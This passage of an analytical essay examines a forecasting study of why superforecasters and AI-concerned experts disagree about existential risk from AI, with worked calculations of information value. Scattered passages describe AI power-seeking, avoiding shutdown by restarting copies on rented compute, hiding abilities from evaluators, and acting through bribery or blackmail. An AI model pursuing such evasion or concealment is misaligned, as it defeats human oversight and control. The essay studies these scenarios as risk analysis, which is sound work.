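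The argument is about the means an AI would need to reach its goals, so counting the goals in this way does not answer it. A moderator pointed out to Blake that exploring the universe or creating beauty would also take energy. Blake expected a very intelligent AI to find abundant power without competing with people, but Xander thought it would want the Earth's resources most at the start of its expansion, when it had few others.

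Eve, a skeptic, raised the most technical objection by quoting Andrei Plakhov, an AI specialist at the Russian technology company Yandex. Plakhov argued that instrumental convergence applies to AI with unlimited goals, such as making as many paper clips as possible. Engineers usually use regularization, which builds a preference for small or simple solutions into the goal. A realistic system would aim to make plenty of clips in a limited time with limited resources, and its reward would level off.

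Suppose the reward for making n clips is n/(n + 1,000,000). A billion clips earn 0.999, and no number can earn more than 1. Even a small penalty for using resources would make it pointless to turn the planet into clips. But if the AI were shut down before it had made any clips, it would lose nearly the whole reward, so it would still have a reason to prevent a shutdown. Stella argued more generally that limited goals can still give an AI dangerous sub-goals, and that it is hard to write limits that avoid this. She also expected someone eventually to build a system with an unlimited goal, which a safely limited system might be too weak to stop.

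Wesley answered Eve with a mathematical result showing that many kinds of decision-maker, including some with limited goals, tend to seek power. Eve replied that seeking power is not the same as killing everyone. Plakhov said a badly designed system might steal, evade taxes or cause fatal accidents, but would not end the world. Wesley thought the same behaviour in a sufficiently powerful system could leave people with very little control over their surroundings, adding "No infinities needed".

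Wesley's result undermines the claim that limiting a goal removes the incentive to seek power. But it doesn't show how often real training produces systems like those it describes, or how far they would go to gain power. So the skeptics were right that theory had not shown extinction to be likely, though Eve's argument was also theoretical and had not shown it to be unlikely.

The groups also disagreed about what an AI would learn from people. One skeptic expected it to absorb human values because engineers would train it on human data. Stella thought it might imitate people's behaviour without adopting their motives. A person can predict an animal's behaviour without thinking like the animal, and an AI trained to imitate people might likewise act quite differently from them in a situation unlike its training.

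Skeptics added that violence uses up resources and is risky. Kim saw a tension in the extinction scenarios, because a very powerful AI would have little need to exterminate people, while a weaker one would have more need but less chance of success. Pascal, from the concerned group, asked whether the skeptics would change their views if an AI could kill everyone with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said yes, and Claire thought people might eliminate ants if it took that small a share of their resources. Pascal agreed to move toward the skeptics' view if extermination would always be difficult.

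Pascal then made a rough estimate. If AI raised world output by 15% a year for 30 years, the economy would grow about 66-fold, and Pascal thought extermination would probably still cost more than 0.1% unless AI invented radically new technologies. At 30% a year, the economy would grow about 2,600-fold, and Pascal thought extermination was fairly likely to cost less than that. The two sides' starting assumptions therefore do not explain the whole dispute. At least this part depends on how powerful AI becomes, and both sides agreed that evidence should count on that question.

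### Theory and possibilism

The concerned group's trust in long theoretical arguments could be a form of possibilism. An argument with many plausible steps describes how a catastrophe could happen, and someone who cannot refute it may start to treat it as a forecast. Blake had this worry about the concerned group, telling Wesley that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". The classic thought experiment also starts from an extreme case, as a worst-case thinker would, by imagining an AI that pursues one goal without limit.

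However, instrumental convergence is a claim about likelihood. It holds that most goals would lead an AI to gather resources, so it would be false if only a few did, whereas a possibilist's argument needs only one such goal. Theory can also be reassuring. Stella, though in the concerned group, argued that if AI improved smoothly, many systems of similar ability might keep one another in check and have reasons to preserve existing institutions. Eve used Plakhov's theory for the same purpose.

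Wesley also denied that the case for concern was long or complicated. Wesley wrote that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, that they seem to be making progress, and that they don't know how to control what it would want. Each claim can be disputed, but this argument is much shorter than the chains of reasoning that skeptics distrusted.

The concerned group may have relied on theory partly because of what they were arguing. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can cite the past, but someone who expects a break with it must explain why, and until the break comes that explanation has to be largely theoretical. This does not make the explanation reliable, but a preference for theory need not come from a preference for worst cases.

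The theoretical argument does not depend on worst-case reasoning, although some people may believe it because they reason that way. FRI wants to find out whether the groups' different attitudes to multi-step arguments would persist in other debates, and whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse. A study could also give both groups equally long arguments, some with alarming conclusions and some with harmless ones. People who trust theory should find both kinds persuasive, while people who reason from the worst case should prefer the alarming ones.

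### Training, personality and incentives

Rosenberg and colleagues do not know why the groups prefer different kinds of reasoning, but they suggest a mixture of knowledge about AI, professional training, personality and social incentives. Training is a plausible cause. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within two years, where expecting little change is often a good strategy. AI safety researchers study systems that do not yet exist, so they must rely more on theory. But several people in the concerned group also had strong forecasting records, so practice at forecasting does not by itself make people skeptical.

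The evidence about personality is thinner. FRI noticed that the skeptics spent more time on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and communicated a great deal by email. It took this as a possible sign of conscientiousness. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. The participants took no personality test, however, and FRI had chosen the skeptics partly for their careful and cooperative work in the tournament. Their punctuality may therefore reflect how FRI selected them, or the habits of experienced forecasters, more than anything connected with their views on AI.

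Social incentives could affect both groups. A safety researcher who came to think the risk was 0.1% might have to reconsider a career and disappoint colleagues, while a superforecaster who announced 20% might look gullible to peers. Each group also trusted its own authorities more than the other's. The study did not measure these pressures, so we can't say which group they affected more.

Explanations of this kind are easy to misuse. In *Psychological Elitism* (2025), as summarised on the Wharton School page *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, Gregory Mitchell and the psychologist Philip Tetlock criticise experts who claim to know the hidden causes of other people's judgments. They argue that such experts deserve deference only if they can show that their own reasoning is free of the distortions they find in others. The same standard would apply to a skeptic who attributes concern about AI to anxiety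 and to a concerned researcher who attributes skepticism to professional habit.

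## What would change each group's mind

In its follow-up study, FRI asked participants which future events would change their forecasts. Their answers are relevant to all three explanations.

### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants and staff thought of about 250 possible cruxes for the forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Many came from video calls between opponents and forum threads on subjects such as robotics and regulation. Every two weeks, FRI turned about 11 of the most promising ideas into forecasting questions with a 2030 deadline. This produced 33 quick questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each.

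FRI also asked participants to spend about an hour thinking about each of four more carefully worded questions. The questions were whether safety evaluators would find certain dangerous abilities in AI, whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size, whether the United States would adopt at least five of 12 policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, and whether world output would rise more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070.

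For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI could then calculate their forecast if it did not happen, because a person's forecast today must equal the probability-weighted average of the forecasts they may hold later. Riley, a concerned participant whose forecast was 30%, gave one event a 20% chance and would lower the forecast to 15% if it happened. If it does not happen, Riley's forecast must rise to (30% − 20% × 15%) / 80%, or about 34%.

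Six of the 647 sets of answers implied a forecast below zero, and FRI dropped them when participants did not correct them. It dropped seven more because they implied a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%, which it took to be a mistake.

### How much an answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. If U is the catastrophe and C is the possible crux, the formula is

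VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability p is from an old probability q:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is based on the log score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. If p is the right probability, KL is how much someone should expect their score to improve by switching from q to p.

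Suppose Anna puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives an event a 35% chance of happening and would raise her forecast to 28% if it did, so she must lower it to 15.7% if it did not. With logarithms to base 10, the two KL terms are about 0.0080 and 0.0027, and the VOI is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. An event has a high VOI only if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a good deal.

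The log scale gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% adds only 0.1 percentage points but doubles the forecast, while a move from 15% to 18% adds three points but raises it by only a fifth. Rosenberg and colleagues think the doubling is often more significant. If catastrophe occurs, the doubling improves the log score by 0.30 and the three-point rise by only 0.08.

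The log scale reduces the advantage of high forecasts but does not remove it. Someone at 18% thinks catastrophe much more likely than someone at 0.2%, so they expect to benefit from the improved forecast more often. By the KL formula, the move from 15% to 18% is still worth about nine times as much as the doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. FRI therefore also divided each VOI by the largest value possible for that person, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That maximum is about 0.24 for someone at 25% and 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%. The doubling is worth 4.9% of its maximum, and the three-point rise is worth 0.8%.

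Anna's event is worth about 2% of her maximum, which was typical of the concerned group's better questions. FRI also looked at each person's own best question, and the median was 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics. For someone whose forecast is 25%, a question is worth 5.3% if the event has a 20% chance of happening and would cut the forecast to about 6%. No earlier study had applied these measures to a debate about AI, so it is hard to say whether these values are unusually low.

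### Why skeptics can expect only small changes

A low forecast limits the chance a person can give to later raising it substantially. Someone at 0.1% cannot coherently give more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because 10% × 1% accounts for all of the 0.1%. Even 10% would require them to be certain, in every other case, that there will be no catastrophe. By the same reasoning, they can give at most a 0.5% chance of reaching 20%, the concerned group's final median.

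The limit was much looser for the concerned participants. Someone with a 25% forecast could coherently see about a 75% chance of lowering it to 1%, provided they expected to become nearly certain of catastrophe otherwise. The skeptics' low VOI therefore does not show that they were closed-minded, since anyone with their forecasts who expected large changes would be contradicting themselves.

The limit applies to how often a forecast can rise, so a rare event can still cause a very large change. Kim, a skeptic at 0.02%, would go to 5% if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. This 250-fold increase is coherent because Kim gave the finding only a 0.1% chance. FRI also recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for each event and the skeptics' own stated updates. For the finding that would move Kim, the skeptics' median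 VOI rose about 120-fold. The skeptics were willing to change their forecasts if they saw this evidence, but they did not expect to see it.

### The question most likely to narrow the gap

To find out whether an answer would bring two people closer together, FRI used the value of discrimination (VOD). Their disagreement D is the KL divergence taken in both directions and added together:

D = KL(first person's P(U), second person's P(U)) + KL(second person's P(U), first person's P(U))

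VOD is the present disagreement minus the disagreement expected after the answer is known:

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C + P(not C) × D if not C]

A positive VOD means the two people should expect their disagreement to shrink, and a negative one means they should expect it to grow. Because they may assign different probabilities to C, FRI used the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise.

In an ideal case, Anna puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and Ben puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. Anna gives such growth a 1% chance and Ben gives it 44%. In 2030, they will agree almost completely whether or not the growth has happened, and the VOD is 99% of its maximum.

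No question in the study came close to settling the disagreement. The best one asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. FRI compared every skeptic with every concerned participant. For 49 of the 121 pairs, the quick or the longer version of this question would narrow the disagreement most. The next-best question came first for only seven pairs.

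Blake and Yael were the middle pair when pairs were ranked by the share of their disagreement removed. Blake was the skeptic who had accused the concerned group of a bias towards catastrophe, and Yael was a concerned participant.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap | Disagreement (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find the three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points | 0.696 |
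| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points | 0.401 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Their odds are 0.176 and 0.460, and the geometric mean is √(0.176 × 0.460) = 0.285, or a probability of 22.2%. The expected disagreement is then 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is 5.35% less than the present 0.493.

Rosenberg and colleagues also give this result in percentage points, writing that the gap should fall from 22.7 to 21.48. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, a fall of 4.5%. They appear to have taken the 5.35% from the log scale and applied it to the 22.7-point gap. The error is small, since the expected narrowing is about one percentage point by either method.

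The gap narrows only if evaluators find none of the three abilities. If they find them, both people become more worried, but Yael's forecast rises much further, so the gap widens. Neither result would bring the two groups' median forecasts close together. The median concerned participant would go from 25% to about 22.8% if evaluators found nothing, since years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance that they would.

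The expected narrowing also depends on whose probability one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, and with Blake's 15%, it is 20.9. In general, a crux can narrow a disagreement on average only if the two people assign different probabilities to its answers. If they assign the same ones, each person's average later forecast equals their present one, so the gap between them cannot be expected to shrink. The same holds on the log scale. The 5.35% is a rough measure of how much of Blake and Yael's disagreement comes from what they expect evaluators to find by 2030.

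Other pairs disagreed more about what the evaluators would find. Flint, a skeptic, gave the finding a 1% chance, and Riley gave it 55%. Learning the answer would remove about 23% of their disagreement, even though Flint's forecast would hardly change either way. For some other pairs, learning the answer would make no difference, and a few would end up further apart.

Participants read the same finding differently for several reasons. Gus, a skeptic whose estimate would rise from 0.5% to 5%, thought it would mean that people were designing AI that was hard to control and increasingly independent. James, another skeptic, objected that AI might have the three abilities "only barely", and that the discovery would lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Ume, a concerned participant, had an estimate that would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that an AI able to do all this would probably hide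 it if it meant harm, so one that showed its abilities to evaluators would probably share human aims.

The wording of the conditions also leaves room for dispute. Zoe, from the concerned group, thought avoiding shutdown would be much harder than it sounds, because activity on rented computers leaves records that people could trace. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked whether it would be enough for an AI to rent computing power from several companies and restart its copies when one was switched off, which the reader thought would be far easier than breaking into secure computing centres. Eve, a skeptic, suspected that safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that an AI had technically met the conditions. If evaluators use the easier reading to report that an AI has met them, skeptics may reasonably decline to make the updates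 they promised.

### What each group most wanted to know

The table below lists the most informative questions with 2030 deadlines. The first five had the highest median value of information (VOI) among skeptics, and the other four had the highest among the concerned. Before any of these events, the median forecast of catastrophe was 0.1% among skeptics and 25% among the concerned.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: forecast if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: forecast if it happens |
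|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |
| AI changes or heavily influences an election result on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 30% |
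| The US and China join a well-funded international body for AI safety | 15% | 0.1% | 25% | 17% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

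The concerned group's median stays at 25% after the evaluators' finding because its members disagreed about which way to update. Eight would become more worried, and three, including Ume, would become less worried.

Apart from questions about their own peers, the two lists have little in common. The skeptics wanted to see weapons capable of causing extinction or an AI acting harmfully in the real world, which fits their view that killing everyone is hard and that theory needs evidence. The concerned group was more interested in whether researchers could make AI safe. For a related study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions about extinction from AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, both kinds of forecaster found questions about concrete harms informative, but superforecasters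 found questions about alignment less informative. The samples were tiny, and many of the experts also belonged to the concerned group in the follow-up, so this adds only weak support.

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because participants would take such a change as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, and that they would not simply be copying their peers. That is plausible, but the stated updates do not fit it neatly. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall by about three-quarters, further than the researchers had moved. If the median superforecaster reached 5%, the median skeptic would go only to 1%. (The superforecasters' question concerned extinction alone, which should if anything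 make their figure lower.)

The concerned group would change its view slightly if superforecasters became more worried, but the median skeptic would not change their view at all if alignment researchers became less worried. Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so their reasons for changing their minds might not persuade him either.

This made the question about alignment researchers' estimates the one most likely to widen the disagreement. The middle pair were Riley, at 30%, and Claire, at 0.0000001%. As in the earlier calculation, Riley would go to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and to about 34% if they did not. Claire would not move in either case. Claire gave the halving a 1% chance and Riley gave it 20%, so the compromise probability is just under 5%. Most likely, then, the researchers stay worried and Riley becomes slightly more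 so, and the expected disagreement rises by about 10%. Claire, like Blake, thought it more likely than the concerned participant did that nothing would happen. Yael would be reassured if the evaluators found nothing, but Riley would become more worried if the researchers did not change their estimates.

The question of whether economic growth would exceed 15% in a year by 2070 was the most informative of all for the concerned group, at about 9% of the maximum. The concerned group gave such growth a 43% chance, and the skeptics gave it 2%. Participants also disagreed about what it would mean. Across both groups, ten would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their forecasts.

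Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, gave opposite answers. Vincent's estimate of the risk would rise to 60% if AI caused explosive growth, because AI useful enough to do that would have much in common with AI able to end the world. Stella's would fall to 1%, because the question excluded output from AI outside human control, and Stella took such growth to mean that people had already learned to control very powerful systems. Agreeing on whether AI will cause explosive growth would therefore not settle how dangerous it is.

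### Red flags and reassurance

VOI gives little weight to unlikely events, so FRI also looked for red flags, events that would greatly raise a forecast if they happened. The clearest red flag for skeptics was a pair of escalating disasters. The first would have to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days, and the second, within three years of the first, would have to kill 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. If AI caused both by 2030, the median skeptic's forecast would rise to 1.3%. The evaluators' finding and an AI interfering in an election would each have a similar effect. Skeptics expected AI to remain fairly weak until 2030 and society to respond well to early signs of harm, and two such disasters would suggest they were wrong about both.

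The concerned group's main warning sign was a long war between major powers, which would raise its median to 40%. Its median would fall to 8% if someone built a language model that never described violence, whatever the input, and could prove its reliability through both tests and sound theory. Participants cared little about the violence itself, but such a proof would mean that researchers understood these models far better than they did in 2023. The median would fall to 9% after an enforced international pause in AI development of at least six months, and to 10% if corporate investment in AI dropped to a quarter of its 2021 level. That drop in investment would also halve the skeptics' median, to 0.05%, which is consistent with their view that dangerous AI would probably come after 2100.

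These updates leave the groups far apart. The median concerned participant would still put the risk at 2% after experts had agreed on a solution to alignment, which is higher than the 1.3% the median skeptic would give after two escalating AI disasters.

### Questions that made no difference

Six questions had no value for the median person in either group:

- whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030
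- whether AI would write several published review articles and several top-ten phone apps on its own
- whether concern about AI would divide Democrats from Republicans
- whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release
- whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence in AI
- whether at least 40% of a panel of experts from other sciences would accept the theory of instrumental convergence

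Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and some pointed out that the US economy had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s.

The result for instrumental convergence is more surprising, because skeptics had complained that nobody had demonstrated it. Ume thought it would be easy to demonstrate, and Wesley said everything depended on who judged the demonstration. Gus had already reviewed one paper that claimed to show it and expected more, but thought they would lead people to stop trusting AI to act on its own. The skeptics who asked for evidence seem to have meant dangerous behaviour by a capable system in the real world, and four laboratory examples would not be enough for most of them.

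Progress in AI's abilities would often do little to change minds either. The median skeptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure, but said that solving one would not change their forecast of catastrophe.

No single question with a 2030 deadline accounts for much of the disagreement. Several together might account for more, but FRI did not ask how people would respond to combinations of events. The effects would not simply add up, because an AI that evades shutdown is also more likely to write better AI without permission. There may also be better questions that nobody in the study thought of. Still, 22 people spent two months looking for good questions, and the result is better explained by different assumptions than by a lack of facts that will emerge within a few years.

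### Whether the concerned group would respond to good news

All eight members of the concerned group who answered the question about a solution to alignment said they would lower their forecasts of extinction if experts agreed on one, and the median would fall from 25% to 2%. This is hard to reconcile with worst-case reasoning in the belief sense, which ignores how likely an outcome is. Someone who reasoned that way should struggle to say what would lower their estimate, since a solution would make extinction much less likely but no harder to picture.

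If alignment were solved, the skeptics' median forecast would remain at 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues write that a solution would not change the skeptics' predictions at all, but their own tables show that seven of ten skeptics lowered their forecasts, evidently by too little to move the median. The concerned group thought avoiding extinction depended mainly on alignment, while the skeptics thought many other things would also have to go wrong for extinction to happen.

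However, it is easy to promise to worry less after an event one hardly expects. The median concerned participant gave the solution only a 5% chance. Someone who would lower their estimate from 25% to 2% if the solution arrived needs to raise it only to about 26% if it does not. The alignment researchers' estimates are a somewhat better test, because the concerned group gave them a 20% chance of halving and would still lower its median to 6% if they did.

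Both of those events also depend on people the concerned group trusts. The group would choose the experts who judged the solution, and the five researchers were prominent in its own field. If concern about AI spreads partly through social pressure, as Blake suspected, the group's members would also become less concerned when their leaders did. The pause and the fall in investment are better evidence in this respect, since both would be public facts and both would lower the median to 10% or less.

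On the evaluators' question, the concerned group's median would fall by only about two points if evaluators found nothing by 2030. This small drop does not tell us whether the group has the habit Furedi described, of drawing no comfort from missing evidence. The group already thought this the likelier outcome, and news that people expect cannot change their forecasts much. Suppose someone's forecast is 25%, and they see a 25% chance that evaluators will find something, which would double their forecast to 50%. If evaluators found nothing, the forecast would still fall only to about 17%.

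Someone whose estimate is too high can still respond sensibly to evidence. If years of imagining disaster had raised a person's estimate from 5% to 25%, they might still lower it sharply if alignment were solved. So these answers are evidence against the concerned group ignoring likelihood, but they don't rule out scenario bias in its current estimate.

### How reliable the hypothetical answers are

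Rosenberg and colleagues found little evidence on whether people can accurately predict how they will change their minds, and forecasters rarely get feedback on such predictions. Events during the study suggest that these predictions can be wrong. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would not affect their forecasts much, yet three lowered theirs during the study because of how governments and the public were responding to AI.

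People may also have had different events in mind. When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person might picture one defying a government, while a skeptic might picture a technicality in a laboratory. They could give different answers and still respond in the same way to any actual event. The questions also didn't separate an event's effects from what it would reveal about the world. Regulation might make AI safer, but it could also be a sign that AI had already become alarming.

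The two escalating disasters are the clearest example of an unstable answer. Concerned participants' median forecast after the disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, well above their starting point, but 17% when they spent about an hour, well below it. Individual answers in the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. A reader of the *Conditional Trees* summary had argued that a warning disaster could lower the risk by frightening people into action. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that the concerned participants had mostly lowered their forecasts for that reason. The skeptics moved the other way, from 0.32% after ten minutes to 1.3% after an hour.

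The answers about regulation were also unstable. In the quick version, the concerned group gave a 65% chance that the United States would adopt at least four of Muehlhauser's 12 policies, and the skeptics gave 15%. In the longer version, the threshold was at least five policies. The concerned group's median fell to 36%, but the skeptics' rose to 50% even though the threshold was higher. All 11 skeptics answered both versions. All 11 concerned participants answered the longer one but only five answered the quick one, so part of that group's change may come from who took part.

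With so few people, many of the rankings are unreliable too. FRI repeatedly redrew its groups at random from the original participants to test how stable the rankings were. The question about alignment researchers' estimates stayed near the top for the concerned group. Among skeptics, the question about superforecasters' estimates ranked above each of the other questions in about three-quarters of the samples. The order of most of the lower questions was largely noise.

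The figure of 2% if alignment is solved came from a ten-minute question, which FRI never repeated at greater length. More thought could easily change the number, but it is less likely to change the direction of the shift, because all eight concerned participants moved the same way. By contrast, they had split over the disasters even in the quick version, with six becoming more worried and two less.

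## Where the two groups' forecasts come closer

Those answers all concerned an existential catastrophe by 2100. At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked both groups about a wider range of outcomes and much later dates, and their forecasts were far closer on several of these questions.

FRI divided the possibilities for 2100 into 11 mutually exclusive outcomes. It defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. It would count such AI as developed once more than 60% of a panel of US economists agreed that it existed. It measured well-being by how people rate their own lives from 0 to 10, using the median country's score. In 2020–2022 that country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

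| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |
| AI cuts the population by more than half, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| AI in use, well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| AI in use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
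| AI in use, well-being below 4, mainly through human misuse | 4% | 2% |
| AI in use, well-being below 4, mainly without human intent | 2.5% | 1% |
| Powerful AI developed but not widely used | 20.4% | 4% |
| Powerful AI not developed | 10% | 12% |
| Other | 1% | 4% |

The medians add up to about 78% for the skeptics and 92% for the concerned group. Medians need not add up to 100%, and several people left "other" blank, so these sums are only approximate.

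The two groups gave almost the same odds that someone will develop powerful AI by 2100. The skeptics' median implies a 90% chance, and the concerned group's implies 88%. Doubts about whether machines can do most intellectual work this century therefore do not explain the skeptics' low forecasts of catastrophe.

### The next thousand years

FRI then grouped six of the outcomes as severe: the three kinds of extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and the two kinds of very low well-being. It asked how likely at least one of them was to happen in each of three periods.

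| When a severe outcome occurs | Skeptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

Going by the last row, the skeptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome within a thousand years and the concerned group gave 40%. Adding the forecasts for the three periods instead gives about 40% for the skeptics and 39% for the concerned group. Either way, the groups differ much more about when AI might do great harm than about whether it ever will.

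Pascal, a concerned participant, guessed that his side saw this century as a "time of perils" while the skeptics expected a fairly constant risk over the next few centuries. His guess is roughly right about the concerned group, which expected very little danger after 2100. The skeptics' forecasts also peak, but a century later. They gave 12% for the years from 2100 to 2200 and 20% for the last period, which covers 823 years, or about 3% a century.

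The concerned group's low figures for later centuries count against the explanation that its members were simply reasoning from worst cases. An AI disaster in 2300 is about as easy to imagine as one in 2060, so people who mistook what they could imagine for what was likely should have worried about both. The group evidently thought that people would either fail to control AI this century or control it permanently.

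The two groups' agreement over a thousand years is limited, because they had different harms in mind. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, reports in its summary *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* that even skeptics saw a 30% chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes", but that figure covers more than extinction. For the period before 2100, the skeptics' medians for the six severe outcomes add up to about 7.6%, with very low well-being accounting for 6.5 percentage points and extinction for only 0.06. The concerned group's medians add up to 23.5%, with extinction accounting for 15.5 points.

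FRI did not ask how the later risk divides among the six outcomes. If the skeptics' proportions stayed the same, their 30% would include only about a 0.2% chance of extinction. Some evidence suggests that they expected extinction to become a larger share of the risk. James, a skeptic, said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Blake, whose forecast for 2100 was 0.2%, had given a 4% chance of extinction by 2200 on another forecasting platform.

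The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Good Judgment also saw much more danger over a longer period. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that in May 2023 they gave a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. They also gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, AI outside human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together, these imply at least a 2.4% risk by 2200 (40% × 6%), before counting any AGI that arrives after 2070. The concerned group's 20% for 2100 is still about eight times as high, but that is a much smaller gap than the original one of more than a hundredfold.

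### Why 2045 or 2450

FRI also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never", which Rosenberg and colleagues take to mean that those skeptics saw a less than 50% chance of it ever happening.

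The skeptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but thought it would take another 350 years to become dominant. FRI read their written reasons and interviewed three of them to find out why. One reason they gave was that an AI able to do 95% of intellectual work would still leave a "long tail" of important tasks to people, as self-driving cars had done. Suppose AI did 95% of the work in an economy instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. Output could rise 20-fold but no further, because the last 5% would take people as long as before. That would be an enormous change, but people would still control something AI needed.

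The skeptics also thought that AI would need physical abilities to gain power over resources, and that these would take longer to develop. They cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning is often easier for machines than the perception and movement that come naturally to people. Quentin, from the concerned group, replied that AI might not need robots, because it could act through computer systems or by bribing or blackmailing people. Two of the skeptics FRI interviewed expected limited gains from training AI on text, but said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do.

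Another reason was the time it takes to adopt a new technology. The skeptics gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, perhaps because it cost too much or because governments agreed to restrain it. The concerned group gave 4%. Ash, a skeptic, argued that people often underestimate how long adoption takes. Quentin considered slow adoption the skeptics' most helpful point.

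The concerned group mostly expected AI to speed up its own development. Teshi thought AI would far surpass human experts soon after matching them. Kim, a skeptic, doubted that a shortage of clever researchers was holding AI back, arguing that Google could afford to hire many more but evidently did not think the results would justify the expense. If AI researchers cost as much as human ones, Kim said, progress would not necessarily accelerate, though lower costs would change the argument. Xander replied that AI researchers would be much cheaper, and that companies needed years to find and train good people. Dean, another skeptic, argued that even a brilliant AI would be limited by the need for chips and data centres, which take years to build.

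These obstacles could plausibly delay AI by years or decades, but they do not obviously explain a difference of four centuries. Much of that difference seems to come from disagreement about whether very capable AI would take control at all. Skeptics gave more weight to futures in which AI remains a tool like the internet, or acts independently but stays under the control of people or other AI systems. Some thought people and AI might gradually merge, with neither displacing the other. Others imagined that AI would cause a collapse, and that humanity would recover and then either control AI or choose not to rebuild it.

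The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had a similar view. Carlsmith had divided the risk by 2070 into six steps. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three: that people could build highly capable AI by then (80% against 65%), that there would be strong incentives to do so (90% against 80%), and that it would be hard to align (58% against 40%). Multiplying these gives about 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith.

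But the superforecasters were much less worried about what would happen next. They put the chance that misaligned AI would do more than $1 trillion of damage at 25%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%. If it did, they thought it had a 5% chance of going on to disempower humanity, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. They gave a 40% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith said 95%. The last three steps multiply to 0.5% for the superforecasters and about 25% for Carlsmith. The superforecasters expected dangerous AI to be harder to avoid than Carlsmith did, but thought people would almost certainly contain it. Their direct estimate for all six steps was 1%, about five times the product of their separate answers. Carlsmith notes that the final step is largely an ethical question about what counts as a catastrophe, so there is less reason to defer to good forecasters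 on it.

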